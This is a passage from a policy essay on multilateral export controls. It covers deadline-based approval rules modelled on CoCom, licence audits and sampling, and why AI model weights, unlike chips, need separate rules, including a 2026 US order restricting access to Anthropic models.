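| 6 | 124 | 124 | 120 | +4 |
| 9 | 121 | 121 | 180 | −59 |
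| 21 | 109 | 109 | 420 | −311 |

At 5 units of harm per sale, automatic approval would be the better rule in all three cases, though only barely in the last, but at 200 units it would be reckless. It might therefore suit a small order of older chips for a known commercial user, but not a lithography machine. CoCom's members made a similar distinction in 1959, when they let small shipments go ahead if nobody objected within 18 days.

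Under this rule, the Americans would not have kept reviewing cases at the same speed. A government that knew a sale was about to pass might hire more reviewers, which is the purpose of the rule, but it might also object to everything it had not finished reading. Exporters would then get quick refusals instead of slow approvals. To discourage this, the members could require a written reason for each objection and let the objection lapse after, say, 30 days unless a minister confirmed it. Ministers would be reluctant to confirm objections to minor items such as drum plotters.

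A deadline also has to allow for incomplete applications. In some of the slowest cases from 1977, the requesting governments took months to supply missing information. A missed deadline should not lead to approval if the exporter's own government caused the delay by not describing the product.

The usual answer is to pause the countdown while a question is pending. Suppose France submits a request and the United States asks about the processor on day 10. If France takes 85 days to reply, the count resumes on day 95 with 22 days left. The request then passes on day 117 unless someone objects, so France has good reason to reply sooner.

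If a request for more data stops the review clock, a reviewer could stall a case by asking one question after another. The members could agree on a standard form for each type of product and let a reviewer stop the clock only once, with a single request in the first ten days. A small shared technical staff could decide whether the missing information mattered and would also help governments with few experts of their own.

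The United States may not want to show shared reviewers its intelligence about a buyer. The reviewers could assess only the product, while governments assess the buyer. A member that objected on the basis of secret intelligence would have to say so, and the published totals could include a count of such objections. If one government used secret evidence in half of its objections, the others could see this and ask why.

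### Checking enforcement

A new group could leave enforcement to each member, as CoCom did. Alternatively, it could have members assess themselves against a common standard, send officials from one country to examine another, or pay outside auditors.

Minimum standards would be easiest to agree on. The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair showed how a two-year limit on prosecutions could protect people whose crimes took longer to discover. Members could require each country to allow at least ten years for prosecution, to have laws that cover technical data and remote services as well as goods, and to employ enough staff to check a fixed share of licences. Anyone can verify most of this by reading a country's laws and budget.

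Checking whether officials do their jobs is harder, and CoCom's self-assessments were poorly suited to it. Auditors could instead draw a random sample of licences and compare the documents with the equipment at its destination. If 5% of a country's licences misdescribed the goods, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time. The auditors would also have to recognise the false description, which means visiting data centres and factories as well as offices.

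Audits would be much less useful against rare fraud. If only one licence in a thousand were false, the same sample would catch a false one less than 6% of the time. Members would still need intelligence, penalties and protection for informers. The Toshiba sales may have come to light because a disappointed trader wrote to CoCom, so it would be sensible to make such reports easier to submit.

Many governments will dislike letting foreign auditors read their licensing files, which contain commercial secrets and sometimes intelligence. At first, members could share the results only with each other and use auditors from countries without a competing industry. The audits would have to include the United States, because allies would be right to object if American officials could inspect Dutch licences but kept the records of H200 sales to themselves.

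A good audit result could also bring easier access to chips. The American rule of November 2026 requires extra chip licences for Malaysia and four other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it may downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion. The US government currently makes these judgements alone. If Malaysia could regain easier access by passing an audit against published standards, it would have a clear reason to invest in enforcement. A Japanese company with careful controls could also qualify on its record, instead of being at a disadvantage because its headquarters is outside the United States.

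Finding out who is using a data centre's chips over the internet is more like checking a bank's clients than finding a milling machine in Leningrad. Auditors can count the chips, but they would need customer records to identify the users, and some customers would use front companies.

### Why models need separate rules

An exception for chips is inherently limited. If a government allows a Chinese company to buy 10,000 chips, the government can limit deliveries to 1,000 a month and halt them if the company turns out to be working for the military. The company keeps the chips already delivered, but they wear out and become outdated, and it cannot turn them into more chips.

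Model weights are a computer file, so a buyer with one copy can make as many more as it likes, and the supplier has nothing further to withhold. A condition that only one laboratory may use the model is almost impossible to check. The buyer can also train the model further, which may remove its developer's safeguards.

Granting a single exception for a model's weights is therefore closer to removing the model from the control list, at least for that buyer and anyone the buyer shares the weights with. The coalition should decide such exceptions under the rule for removals or a stricter one, and it should never treat a member's silence as consent. The precedent would matter less than it does for chips, because the weights might already have spread before anyone made a second request.

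Members could reduce the need for such exceptions by offering access to a model instead of its weights. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can limit how much a customer uses it, keep records and cut the customer off. A customer could still use the model's answers to help train another model, but the developer has a chance to notice.

An American order in June 2026 showed that this kind of control can be both powerful and clumsy. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, to shut off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the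 company agreed to more safeguards.

Cody thinks the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may partly explain it, though the new safeguards could also have satisfied the government. Access that a company had shut off came back when the order ended, but the order would not have affected weights that someone had already downloaded.

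The order also treated Dutch and Chinese engineers alike. A coalition could agree on which countries' users may have access and what developers must check about those users. It could also give companies time to build the necessary systems before an emergency.

Foreign availability is a stronger objection to controlling models than to controlling chips. If a rival supplier can provide 20% of the chips that China wants, the control still affects the other 80%. But once a model's weights are published, anyone with the computers to run it can use it, so controlling the weights of a similar model does little except handicap the company that made it.

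The members could drop a control automatically when a comparable model became available for download. They would have to define "comparable", and a general test score would be a poor guide because two models might be equally good at writing software while only one could help someone design a dangerous virus. The members should compare the models on the ability that led them to impose the control, and the shared technical staff could run the same tests on both.

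Automatic removal would give a company in any member country an incentive to publish its own weights, because doing so would end the control for everyone. National discretion would let the most permissive government end the control for the whole group. With chips, the other members could respond by reducing later shipments, but published weights require no later shipments. Members that want to control models would need to agree on a rule for publication before spending much time on a procedure for exceptions.
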